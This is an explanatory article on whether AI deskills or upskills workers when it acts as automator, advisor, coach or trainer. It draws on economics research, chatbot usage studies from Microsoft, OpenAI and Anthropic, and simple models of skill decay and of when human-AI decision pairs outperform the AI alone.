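# AI as coach, trainer or advisor to workers

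## What does it mean for AI to coach, train or advise a worker?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of a person's work, such as answering a customer's complaint with nobody else involved. It can also help the person do the work, by suggesting a reply to the support worker handling the complaint or letting a new recruit practise on invented ones. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this help cheap to offer in most workplaces, because a single model can answer questions, comment on a draft and write exercises. The role the software plays matters a good deal to the person using it, because over a year or two the same product may leave one worker more skilled and another less so, and it may change how many workers an employer wants.

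### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, or units of work. O\*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, splits about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used O\*NET's categories to classify 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, recording separately what the user wanted to get done and what the AI did in response.

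An aircraft mechanic inspects planes, works out why a warning light has come on, chooses tests, replaces faulty parts, checks the regulations and fills in the paperwork. About 161,000 people did this job in the United States in 2024, for median pay of $79,000. Doing it unsupervised requires vocational training and a federal certificate. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use the job to compare several hypothetical AI tools, two of which show the basic distinction well.

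Their "Automator" uses cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat to give an untrained person instructions on what to do next. The person still does the manual work, but AI does the inspecting and diagnosing. This is automation, meaning that AI performs a task that a worker used to perform. Their "Assistant" leaves the diagnosis to a trained mechanic, who uploads test data, photographs and notes and receives recommendations on which tests to run and which procedures to follow. Because the mechanic still performs the task, with help from AI, this is augmentation.

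The same tool often automates some tasks and augments others. The Assistant, for example, also completes the mechanic's paperwork, so it automates one task in the job while it augments another. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) draws on earlier research to make the same point, that automating some tasks can augment labor elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to ask whether AI has automated or augmented a particular task, but not "the mechanic". To judge what has happened to the job as a whole, Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offer a useful distinction. Automation removes the expertise and may leave the labor behind, whereas collaboration removes supporting tasks and leaves the expertise.

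The bundle of tasks that makes up a job can also change. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes recent theory in which the boundaries of a job depend on a tradeoff between the gains from specialization and the difficulty of coordinating many specialists. AI can shift that balance, leading employers to regroup tasks into different jobs. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) write that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks." They model a job with two tasks, where AI can either assist with one of them inside the job or supply it alone while a human supplies the other. If the tasks are easy to separate, AI takes one over and the job narrows. If they aren't, AI improves the work and the human stays in the job. A mechanic's paperwork looks easy to split off, but diagnosis and repair look harder to separate, since the person who opens the panel often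 learns something that the diagnosis needs.

### Two meanings of complementarity

People who favor augmentation often say that AI should "complement" workers. The word has two technical senses, and the literature uses both.

Economic complementarity means that better or cheaper AI raises the value of a worker's labor and the demand for it. If software can read a plane's sensor logs at almost no cost, a mechanic who can act on the readings may become more valuable to the airline. But Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that technologies that help people work faster "are not guaranteed to boost labor demand or earnings." In their example, an electrician who swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper finishes more installations per day, but earns less if the price of an installation falls by more than output rises.

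Team complementarity is about performance. It means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Researchers usually write it in terms of errors, as in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) and *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). Measure the error of the human alone, of the AI alone and of the pair on the same cases; then the pair shows team complementarity if

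error(pair) < the smaller of error(human) and error(AI).

This standard is demanding because the pair must outperform both the unaided human and the AI alone. If the AI would have done better alone, the human made the result worse. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a case that met the standard. People managed stock with recommendations from a conventional optimization algorithm, and some also had recommendations from an LLM. Those with the LLM averaged a score of 0.534, about 10% above the 0.484 averaged by the better of the two alternatives, human without LLM or LLM without human.

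A worker can have either kind of complementarity without the other. An experienced mechanic and an AI may together catch more faults than either would alone, yet the mechanic's pay may fall because the AI also lets novices catch nearly as many. Software that fills in every form correctly without human help may make an hour of the mechanic's time more valuable, even though there is no team result to measure.

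### Advisor, coach and trainer

"Augmentation" covers many arrangements, which differ in who produces the output, who makes the decisions, and what the worker can do afterwards without the AI.

| Role of the AI | Who produces the output? | Who decides? | What can the worker do later, without the AI? | For the aircraft mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | The AI | The AI, within limits that people set | Perhaps less, for lack of practice | Software diagnoses the fault and dictates the repair |
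| Advisor | The worker, using the AI's information or recommendation | The worker | The role leaves this open | Software suggests a test; the mechanic runs it or picks another |
| Coach | The worker | The worker | More | The mechanic writes a diagnosis; software points to a symptom it fails to explain |
| Trainer | The worker, on practice cases only | The worker | More | Software simulates faults for the mechanic to trace, with no real plane at stake |

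An AI advisor gives information or a recommendation, and the worker decides what to do. The typical danger is over-reliance, which means following the AI's output when it is wrong. A mechanic who runs whatever test the AI suggests is still formally in charge of the decision but is in practice leaving it to the AI.

A coach improves what the worker can do without it, usually through guidance or feedback on real work. *An Ontology of Co-Creative AI Systems* (2023) defines a coach, as in sports, as one who takes no direct part in making the thing but helps the person refine the skill of making it. Coaching and advising can overlap, according to the same ontology, because a coach may also give advice that the person can act on at once. For example, a worker who is told "Check the hydraulic line before you replace the pump" can do so immediately and may later remember to do it without being told.

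A trainer builds skill through practice or review away from live work. The hypothetical Assistant that Acemoglu and colleagues describe does some of this too, by generating realistic cases for mechanics to work through, much like a flight simulator. The same product can therefore be an advisor and a trainer at different times.

How people use software shows whether it is an advisor, but under these definitions it is a coach or trainer only if workers later do better on their own. If a vendor sells "AI coaching" that doesn't lead to this improvement, the software is only an advisor.

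### The steroids, sneakers, coach framework

Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild (2023), in *Steroids, Sneakers, Coach*, sort uses of AI by what they do to a person's abilities. The three, who work at Microsoft Research in New York, circulated the idea as a short paper in September 2023 and published a revised version in Harvard Business Review that December as *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI*. The analogy places uses of AI on a spectrum from bad to good, with three marked points.

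Hofman and colleagues compare the most harmful way of using AI to taking steroids, which improve performance now but leave the user worse off later. In their example, a student assigned to read a passage and critique it pastes the passage into ChatGPT and hands in the critique it writes. The student finishes in an instant but misses the practice the assignment was meant to provide. Such a student might slowly lose the ability to critique a text, or might never acquire it.

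Sneakers are the middle case. Runners in Nike's carbon-soled shoes go 4–5% faster on average and are no weaker when they take the shoes off. The matching AI example is an analyst with an international survey whose respondents wrote free-form answers in 20 languages. An LLM translates the answers into one language, scores each as positive or negative and pulls out the main themes. The analyst saves a lot of time and still applies judgment and curiosity to the results. Hofman and colleagues assume that this doesn't harm the analyst's skills, but they don't measure it. The assumption seems safe for translation, since few analysts ever read 20 languages. It is less obviously safe for picking out themes, because reading raw answers may be how junior analysts learn what to look for.

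The coach is at the good end of the framework. In one example, an IT professional is studying for a certification test on a complex new system. An LLM trained on the system's documentation writes practice questions, makes them harder as the learner improves and explains mistakes. The learner keeps the skill after the tutoring ends. This tutor works away from live systems, so it is a trainer in the stricter sense, but the framework uses "coach" for both roles. Hofman and colleagues also mention their own online experiment, in which people who got LLM explanations while practicing standardized math problems later solved similar problems better by themselves.

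#### One tool, any point on the spectrum

AI tools are much harder to tell apart than a drug, a shoe and a coach are in sports. Hofman and colleagues note that many AI tools are small variations on one underlying technology, so choices about design and use can move a tool from one end of the spectrum to the other.

The framework's example of design is the spell checker. A checker that marks a misspelled word and offers the right spelling improves the text as much as one that silently corrects each word as the writer types, but only the first gives the writer a chance to learn, which makes it more like a coach. The September version of the framework adds the example of satellite navigation, where a "north up" map helps drivers who want to learn the layout of an area while they follow the route.

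How people use an AI matters as much as how it is designed. The student with the homework could have written a critique first and then asked ChatGPT for objections to it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) report that among undergraduates with the same AI, learning gains lasted for those who used it as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

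Norms matter because the right use of a tool depends on who is using it. People accept a banker using a calculator to work out compound interest, but few would give one to a child learning to add. Hofman and colleagues expect similar norms to develop around AI and to change over time, as they did when web search replaced the library as the place to look things up. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Those averages don't settle whether a child learning to add should use a calculator, but they do suggest that intuition is a poor guide to which tools are steroids.

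The last caveat is that losing a skill isn't always harmful. Societies let some skills lapse on purpose. People once prized long division, the spelling of obscure words and the use of a slide rule. They hardly miss these skills now, because a calculator or spell checker is nearly always at hand and they have used the time to learn other things. Hofman and colleagues expect detailed knowledge of programming syntax to go the same way. A mechanic who forgets the layout of a compliance form has probably lost nothing of value, but losing the ability to trace a fault without software matters if the software ever fails or makes a mistake. The framework identifies a decline in skill, and people then have to judge whether the skill was worth keeping. That judgment seems to depend on how reliably the tool will be available and whether anyone needs the skill to check the tool's work. Hofman and colleagues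 warn businesses about relying on a tool's availability, since a workforce with only one way to solve a problem is vulnerable.

#### Why use can decide the outcome

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) derives a similar classification from a mathematical model. Krakauer calls a tool "complementary" if the user's competence persists after the tool is gone and "competitive" if the user grows dependent on it. This is a third meaning of "complementary". A language model can be either complementary, like a paper map, or competitive, like satellite navigation, which computes the route out of the user's sight.

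The core of the model is one equation. Let *c* be competence without the tool, *M* the highest competence a user can build with that tool, and *x* the share of steps that the user hands over to it. Then

rate of change of *c* = *r*(1 − *x*)(*M* − *c*) − *m x c*.

The first term is learning, which comes only from the steps people do themselves, and the second is decay, which comes from the steps they hand over. If *r* and *m* are equal and *x* stays constant, competence settles at (1 − *x*)*M*, so a mechanic who hands over half the diagnostic steps ends up at half the attainable level. In the full model *x* also changes, because people whose competence has fallen hand over more, which lowers it further. Two mechanics with the same software can therefore end up at opposite levels of competence depending on how much each knew at the start, so a single tool could be a steroid for a novice and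 something much better for an expert. *M* depends on the tool, and Krakauer identifies it with transparency, the fraction of the tool's workings that a user can reconstruct. All this is theory, and Krakauer grades the evidence for the two-outcome result as moderate and indirect.

### A test with two measurements

The framework can be used as a test by measuring a worker's performance twice, first with the AI and later without it. The idea is older than LLMs. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with it, from effects *of* the technology, which appear when the person works without it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the distinction to employers. It makes sense to observe the worker and the AI together because the employer receives what they jointly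 produce. The employer also needs the worker to understand, correct and defend that work, which requires a separate observation without the AI.

Suppose four groups of apprentice mechanics practice diagnosing faults. One group has no AI, and each of the others uses a different AI tool. Some weeks later all four take a test without AI. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group (invented numbers) | Practice score | Later score, no AI | Assisted gain | Lasting effect |
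|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 60 | – | – |
| AI as steroid | 80 | 52 | +20 | −8 |
| AI as sneaker | 80 | 60 | +20 | 0 |
| AI as coach | 80 | 68 | +20 | +8 |

The assisted gain is the improvement in performance while the AI is available, here 80 − 60 = 20. The lasting effect is measured later, when everyone works without AI. It is the score of people who had used the AI minus the score of people who had not. A manager who looks only at the practice scores sees three equally good tools. Researchers have made the same mistake. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticize a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to study "student learning" and reported a large average effect on academic performance (0.7 standard deviations). They argue that much of this effect is probably success on the task at hand rather than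 learning.

A drop in performance when the AI is taken away does not by itself show that using it did harm. In the table, the steroid group drops 28 points, the sneaker group 20 and the coach group 12. Even the best tool produces a drop, because the apprentices have lost a useful aid. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the removal of any helpful resource. To judge whether the AI did harm, the apprentices have to be compared with people who had a different history.

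Comparing the same people before and after has the opposite flaw, since people without AI also change. If practice had raised the no-AI group's score from 60 to 66, the sneaker group's later score of 60 would mean a lasting effect of −6. Nobody in the sneaker group would have got worse, but they would have missed what they could have learned. Researchers can detect this failure to acquire a skill, as opposed to the loss of one, only with a comparison group.

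Real results are less clear-cut than the table, which keeps the assisted gain at 20 to isolate the later difference. A coach that makes people think before it answers might well slow them down at first, so the assisted gain could be smaller or absent. A true sneaker has a lasting effect of exactly zero, which researchers cannot distinguish from a modest loss in a small study. The delay before the second test matters because an effect can fade. A single score can also hide opposite changes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss medical trainees who, after working with a biased AI, did slightly better unaided on some cases and repeated its errors on others.

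### What the framework leaves out

The terms steroid, sneaker and coach describe what AI does to a person's skill, not how many people an employer will want or at what wage. It is easy to assume that a tool that makes workers better is also good for their jobs.

If each invented score is the number of repairs a mechanic completes in a month, an airline that needs 6,000 repairs a month needs 100 mechanics at 60 repairs each. With AI, each mechanic completes 80, so the airline needs 75, whether the AI is a steroid, a sneaker or a coach. If the airline later switched the AI off, it would need 116 mechanics after the steroid but only 89 after the coach. The coach improves the mechanics' skill the most, so the airline needs fewer of them than it did originally even after the AI is off. This arithmetic assumes a fixed amount of work. Cheaper maintenance might lead airlines to order more of it,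 and the number of mechanics could then hold steady or rise, regardless of whether they had learned anything.

An AI coach can also lower the pay of people who already have the skill it teaches. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their Assistant, which helps novices become expert sooner, may expose experienced mechanics to new competition, so they decline to call such tools unambiguously "pro-worker". Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that schools do the same thing. Mass literacy ended the premium earned by the few who could read and write, but hardly anyone concludes that universal education is bad for workers. Both sides accept that spreading a skill makes it less scarce, which helps those who gain it and may lower the pay of those who already had it. They disagree about whether to call a tool that does this "pro-worker".

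The framework also describes AI's effect on only one user at a time. The LLM that translates the survey is a sneaker for the analyst, but it automates the work of a translator who would otherwise have done the job. Nor does a loss of skill necessarily mean a loss of jobs. Ride-hailing apps removed the need for drivers to know their city, which is a clear case of deskilling. Yet Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to everyone else's.

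## How often does AI play a supporting role in practice?

People who use AI through a chat window ask it for help about as often as they hand it a whole task. Businesses that build a model into their own software mostly hand it whole tasks. The evidence comes from AI companies, which use their own models to sort millions of logged conversations, and each company defines support differently. Microsoft's researchers compare what the user wants with what the AI does. Anthropic looks at how involved the user stays, and OpenAI looks at whether the user asked a question or requested a piece of work.

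### How Microsoft sorted 200,000 conversations

Tomlinson and colleagues studied 200,000 conversations that users in the United States had with Bing Copilot, a free public chatbot, between January and September 2024. Half are a random sample of all such conversations. Each conversation in the other half includes at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gave the researchers a sign of whether users were satisfied.

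The chat logs don't record users' occupations, but O\*NET's tasks belong to particular jobs. Data scientists and web developers, for example, have separate programming tasks that look identical in a chat log. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore used a broader level of the same database, made up of 332 "work activities" that many occupations share, with a single activity covering all programming.

In one of their examples, a person is trying to figure out how to print a document, and Copilot explains how. An LLM, GPT-4o, first summarizes the conversation and describes each side of it in the style of an O\*NET activity. It then goes through the activities twice, once to judge whether the user is trying to perform each one and once to judge whether the chatbot is performing it. It classifies the user's goal as operating office equipment and the AI's action as training others to use equipment.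 If the person had pasted in a report and asked for spelling corrections, the user's goal and the AI's action would have matched the same activity, editing written materials.

In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no activity in common, as in the printer example. Users mostly wanted to gather information, write or communicate with other people. The AI mostly provided information, explained things, wrote, taught and advised. Training others on operational procedures made up 17.9 times as large a share of AI actions as of user goals, and coaching 10.6 times as large a share. Buying goods or services made up 118 times as large a share of user goals as of AI actions. In the introduction to the July 2025 version of their paper, the researchers described the AI as serving the user, often as "a coach, advisor, or teacher".

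#### How far to trust the labels

Three of the researchers independently labeled a sample of conversations and set aside 100 of them to test the model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa averaged about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between the model and a person. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but mainly because nearly all of the activities clearly don't fit a given conversation.

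Much of the disagreement has no right answer. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects could be researching a healthcare issue or obtaining information about a product. The labels are good enough to show that advising is far more common on the AI's side than on the user's, but not to support fine comparisons. Labeling errors probably also inflate the 40% figure. If both sides of a conversation share one activity, a single missed label makes them look completely different, but a wrong label rarely creates an overlap because matches are rare.

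The instructions given to the labeling model also affect the 40% figure. They classify a user who asks for technical support as resolving a technical issue, and a chatbot that answers as providing support. This is sensible, since the person asking for advice isn't the advisor, but it means that almost any question-and-answer exchange will tend to have different activities for the user and the chatbot. The 40% therefore partly reflects how often people ask chatbots questions.

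### From conversations to an occupation's score

Tomlinson and colleagues combine the labels into an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. For occupation *i*, the score from the user's side is

score*ᵢ* = sum over activities *j* of *wᵢⱼ* × [*fⱼ* ≥ 0.0005] × *cⱼ* × *sⱼ*.

The weight *wᵢⱼ* is the activity's share of the job. It comes from O\*NET's surveys, in which workers say whether a task is relevant to their job and rate its importance from 1 to 5. The researchers raise 2 to the power of the importance rating, so a task rated 5 counts 16 times as much as a task rated 1.

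*fⱼ* is the activity's share of all Copilot use. The bracket equals 1 if that share is at least 0.05% and 0 otherwise, so activities that people rarely bring to Copilot add nothing. *cⱼ* is the completion rate, the fraction of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, as classified by a smaller model.

*sⱼ* measures scope, as the fraction of conversations in which the AI showed it could handle a "moderate" or larger share of the whole activity. The model estimated this share for every match, on a six-step scale from "none" to "complete". A user who asks what a mitochondrion is, for example, gets help with only a small part of biological research. People and the model agreed less well on scope than on the activities themselves.

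Suppose a job is 40% answering customers' questions and 60% moving stock. Users often bring such questions to Copilot, which completes 90% of them and shows at least moderate scope in 60%. The user-side score is then 0.4 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.22. Moving stock adds nothing because hardly anyone asks a chatbot about it. The researchers repeat the calculation for the AI's actions and average the two scores, so an AI-side score of 0.18 would give the job 0.20 overall.

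In the July 2025 version, interpreters and translators came first, at 0.49. Support workers, whom O\*NET calls customer service representatives, scored 0.44 and roofers 0.01. Passenger attendants came third, at 0.47, which shows a weakness in the method. Giving people "general assistance" is a large part of an attendant's job, and chatbots do it constantly, but they can't lift a bag into a rack. A later version of the paper adds a second set of weights that excludes tasks that require the worker to touch or move something.

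The scores rank occupations but don't measure the share of a job that AI can do, because that share depends on how much use an activity needs in order to count. Tomlinson and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05% of use. At 1%, almost no workers would have half their work covered, while at 0.01%, almost all of them would.

Two other results bear more directly on whether AI is better at supporting people or replacing them. Scope was consistently lower for AI actions than for user goals, so Copilot could help with a larger part of an activity than it could perform itself. Users were also less satisfied when Copilot gave them encouragement or product advice than when it helped them encourage or advise somebody else. These conversations involved different people and different requests, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that in 2024 the chatbot was more useful for supporting a human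 advisor than for replacing one.

### Copilot in the workplace

Bing Copilot was a public chatbot, and many of its users weren't at work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to M365 Copilot Chat, which comes with Microsoft's office software. It estimates that 82% to 89% of Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. The paper's main sample for work activities has 105,000 conversations from February 2026.

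Editing documents is the most common activity, accounting for 22% of users' goals and 16% of Copilot's actions, so here the AI is doing the same thing as the user. In other activities, goals and actions differ as they did in 2024. Providing information to clients and customers makes up about 1% of goals but 9% of actions, and advising others on the design or use of technology makes up almost none of the goals but about 3% of actions.

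The share for "Coach others" rounds to zero on both sides. Office use clearly includes the advisor role that Tomlinson and colleagues named, but little of the coach role. Some coaching may be recorded under other labels, since a conversation in which Copilot comments on a worker's draft could count as editing. But there is little sign that office workers go to Copilot to be coached.

#### From search to editing

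Counts and colleagues also tracked about 5.3 million prompts over 114 days, from June to September 2025. Requests for information fell from 38% of prompts to 33%. Requests to refine existing text rose from under 22% to 28.5%, while the share asking for new text stayed level. The researchers conclude that workers are moving from using chat as a search engine to treating it as a collaborator. They add that the period is short and that the total number of prompts grew, so people may be searching as much as ever. Information was still the most common request in February 2026.

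The shift towards editing may mean that AI plays less of a supporting role. A worker who uses AI to look up a regulation still has to write the memo, but one who pastes in a rough memo and asks for a clean version has automated part of the writing. Like a spell checker that corrects silently, a tool that returns finished prose gives the worker little reason to look at what changed.

The balance also depends on the job. Among people in real estate and property management, 38% of prompts asked Copilot to refine text and 30% asked for information. For engineers and architects, the figures were 19% and 39%. All of these data come from the chat window, and Counts and colleagues left out the features built into the applications. Those features perform tasks for the user, such as summarizing an email thread in Outlook. The full product therefore probably performs tasks more often, and advises less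 often, than the chat data suggest.

### Asking and doing

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's researchers, classifies ChatGPT messages by what the user wants. About 49% of messages were "asking", in which the user wants information or advice, perhaps to make a decision. About 40% were "doing", in which the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code. The rest were neither. Among work messages, doing was more common than asking, at about 56%.

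Use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, differs in a similar way between home and work. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by their main output. Explanations were the most common overall (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). But more than 80% of the conversations that produced guidance were personal. Work conversations most often produced a document or report (20%), and only 9% produced an explanation. Among personal conversations, 25% produced an explanation and 6% a document.

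Much of AI's reputation as an advisor comes from people asking about their health, money and meals. At work, people more often want AI to produce something they can send to someone else.

In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examine ChatGPT use inside companies that pay for it. Six months after a company signed up, more than half of its active users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Early-career workers and trainees were the heaviest users, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same company. They also have the most to learn from doing such work themselves. Message counts don't show whether a trainee asked why a formula fails or asked for the finished spreadsheet.

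### Automation and augmentation in Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on Anthropic's usage data, sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives an instruction, such as to translate a document, and takes the result. In a "feedback loop", the user looks at the result and asks for a change, such as a more casual tone. The other three count as augmentation. In these, the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check work already done.

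| Claude.ai conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Directive (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

These figures come from the January 2026 report, in which Anthropic (2026) suggests that new features, including memory and file creation, may have drawn users back to working alongside Claude after August. Augmentation then edged up to 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Anthropic still sees an underlying trend towards automation in the data to November, because automation's share remained higher than in January 2025. Three readings that rose and then fell seem weak evidence for a trend, and the users also changed during that year.

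The categories also differ from the usual economic meanings of augmentation and automation. The classifier measures how involved the user stays, which is only loosely related to who does the work. A manager who goes through six drafts of a report with Claude counts as augmented even if Claude wrote every sentence. Translating a menu for a tourist counts as automation, although no worker previously did that task for the tourist.

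#### Why the shares depend on the product

Claude.ai is a chat window, but many businesses reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and use the replies, often without anybody reading them. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. This difference is to be expected, because software that uses the API often runs with no user present, such as a program that sorts incoming invoices overnight.

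The 77% figure is probably out of date. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) says automation fell sharply in the API data by February. It also says coding work moved from the chat window to the API, largely through Claude Code, which lets the model read and change files and run programs itself. A programmer usually works with Claude Code and corrects it, so its arrival in the API data could lower the measured share of automation even while the model does more of the programming. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

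Users delegate more to Claude in Claude Code than in chat, even on the same tasks. For the June report, Anthropic rated how much users left Claude to decide in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code had more autonomy than chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) for 26 of 31 kinds of output, by 0.37 points on average. About two-thirds of that gap came from users delegating more on the same tasks. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

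Stronger models explain only some of the difference. When Anthropic compared only conversations served by Sonnet, its mid-range model, Claude Code still showed 0.26 points more autonomy. The users may also differ, since someone who opens a coding tool to write a blog post is probably comfortable delegating. But product design seems to matter a good deal, as Hofman and colleagues' framework would predict.

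The shares also depend on what is counted. Suppose an analyst asks Claude five quick questions in the morning and gives Claude Code one job that runs all afternoon. The log contains five supportive conversations and one automated session, even though most of the work was automated. API data have the opposite problem, because Claude Code breaks a job into many small calls and each one counts separately. This matters more as agents take on longer jobs. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic notes that the tool's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

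### What usage says about AI's role

Even if the AI mostly explains and advises in chat logs, it doesn't follow that AI is mostly an advisor to workers, or from there that AI is good for workers. Both conclusions need evidence that chat logs don't contain.

#### A chatbot can only answer in text

In 2024, Copilot couldn't press the button on a printer or pay for a flight. When a user wanted to do either, it could at most explain how, which the classifier recorded as teaching or advising. In Tomlinson and colleagues' data, the activities most skewed towards the user rather than the AI are buying things, making financial transactions and athletic activities. An AI agent with a web browser and a payment card can now do the first two. If a user asked for a flight, the agent would buy it, and the classifier would record the same activity for both the user and the AI.

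The 40% figure therefore reflects both the products of 2024 and how people used them. Anthropic's blog posts show how quickly AI's role can change when the tool changes. Much the same request went from taking 13 rounds of conversation to taking a single prompt.

The limits of a chat window only partly explain why people iterate with Claude. Claude can write a blog post in a chat window in one go, yet people still went back and forth with it 13 times. Some users clearly want a say in the result or don't trust the first draft. The March report found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate with Claude, and much less likely to delegate through directive requests. Early adopters may be different kinds of people, but if experience alone led users to hand everything over, we would expect the opposite pattern.

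#### Advice to one worker may be another worker's job

Before chatbots, the person with the printer problem might have called the office's technical support. Tomlinson and colleagues recognize this, describing the AI's action as work that a third party might otherwise have done. The same conversation that supported the employee also automated a task for the technician who didn't get the call.

This is why support workers score so high. Most of their job is answering questions, which is also most of what a chatbot does. Teachers, librarians and financial advisors are in a similar position. The more AI advises other workers, the more its work overlaps with that of people who advise for a living.

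Whether a conversation displaced anyone depends on what the user would have done without AI. Many would have searched the web, asked a colleague or given up. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the logs, or identify the user's job. Athletic activities and food preparation appear in the data because people ask about exercise and cooking, so they are weak evidence about the work of athletes or chefs.

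#### A lesson in the log may have taught nothing

The label "train others to use equipment" applies once Copilot has given the instructions, whether the user prints without help from then on or keeps coming back with the same question. By the stricter definition, Copilot was a trainer or coach only if the user learned to print without help, and checking that would require a later test without Copilot.

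Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their conversations from May and June 2026. About 68% said they learn more with AI, and the share was about the same whether or not they delegated heavily. If these self-reports are accurate, they count against the worry that delegating tasks stops people from learning.

This is weak evidence, however, because the respondents were regular users who chose to answer, about 30% of them worked in computing and mathematical jobs, and they were judging themselves. People who have just read a clear explanation easily mistake following it for being able to reproduce it. Anthropic accepts that the survey doesn't rule out skills eroding. It adds that a skill can erode even as it becomes more valuable, and even while the person reports learning more.

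#### The scores don't predict job losses or gains

Tomlinson and colleagues warn against treating applicability scores as forecasts, or the 40 highest-scoring occupations as a list of jobs about to disappear. They also reject the more hopeful reading that activities AI performs lead to lower pay and activities it assists lead to higher pay, because their data do not cover what employers did next.

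They point out that if AI makes software developers 50% more productive, a company might hire fewer of them or more. The reasoning is the same as for the airline and its mechanics, and the conversation logs would look alike in either case. They cite the cash machine, which took over a core task of bank tellers. It made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

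## When does AI advice improve a worker's decisions?

In experiments, workers with AI advice make better decisions on average than workers without it. But when the AI is better at the task than the worker, the advised worker usually does worse than the AI would have done alone. To outperform both the AI alone and an unadvised worker, the advised worker has to be good at spotting which of the AI's recommendations are wrong.

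### Where advice goes wrong

A worker who takes advice from an AI forms a view, sees the AI's advice, weighs the two and decides. For example, a mechanic who suspects that a faulty sensor set off a warning light might have to weigh that against diagnostic software that points to a failing pump.

A mechanic's own view is useful only if it draws on information the software lacks, such as an odd noise when the engine started. A mechanic who reads the screen first may never form a separate view to weigh against the software's recommendation. Mechanics can also easily misunderstand what a recommendation is based on. If the software used only the sensor readings that the mechanic has already studied, its recommendation is less independent of the mechanic's view than it seems.

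Workers can rely too much on AI advice or reject it without good reason. The mechanic would be over-relying on the software if he replaced a working pump because it recommended doing so. He would be rejecting its advice unjustifiably if he replaced the sensor when the software was right about the pump. Over-reliance is especially wasteful when it leads workers to ignore what they alone know, as when the mechanic discounts the noise because the software's answer didn't mention it. The same worker can make both errors on different cases, so the share of advice that workers follow is a poor measure of how well they use it.

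Deciding is harder when the advice is open-ended. A shopkeeper who asks an AI how to raise profits gets a list of ideas, and then has to choose which to use and carry them out well.

### How good the worker's judgment has to be

Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is for a worker and an AI together to beat a good AI alone. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a part needs replacing, the worker alone might be right 70% of the time and the AI alone 80%. If their errors are independent, the worker is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

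| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker right | 56% | 14% |
| Worker wrong | 24% | 6% |

In 62% of cases the two agree, and the worker has no reason to change the answer. They disagree in the other 38%. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the worker backs the right side, then

accuracy of the pair = 0.56 + 0.38*q*.

Workers with AI advice beat the AI's 80% only if *q* exceeds 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. The AI is right in that same share of disagreements, so a worker who always defers to it only matches its accuracy. To beat their own 70%, workers only need a *q* above 37%. A worker who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin is right 75% of the time, which is better than working alone but worse than leaving the decision to the AI. Advice can therefore improve people's decisions even if they can't tell when to trust it.

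For a worker who is right with probability *h* and an AI that is right with probability *a*, the threshold is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

It rises quickly as the AI improves.

| Worker right 70% of the time | AI right 80% | AI right 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they disagree | 38% | 32% |
| Share of disagreements the worker must get right to beat the AI | 63% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the pair if the worker tosses a coin | 75% | 82.5% |
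| Accuracy of the pair if the worker always backs the right side | 94% | 98.5% |

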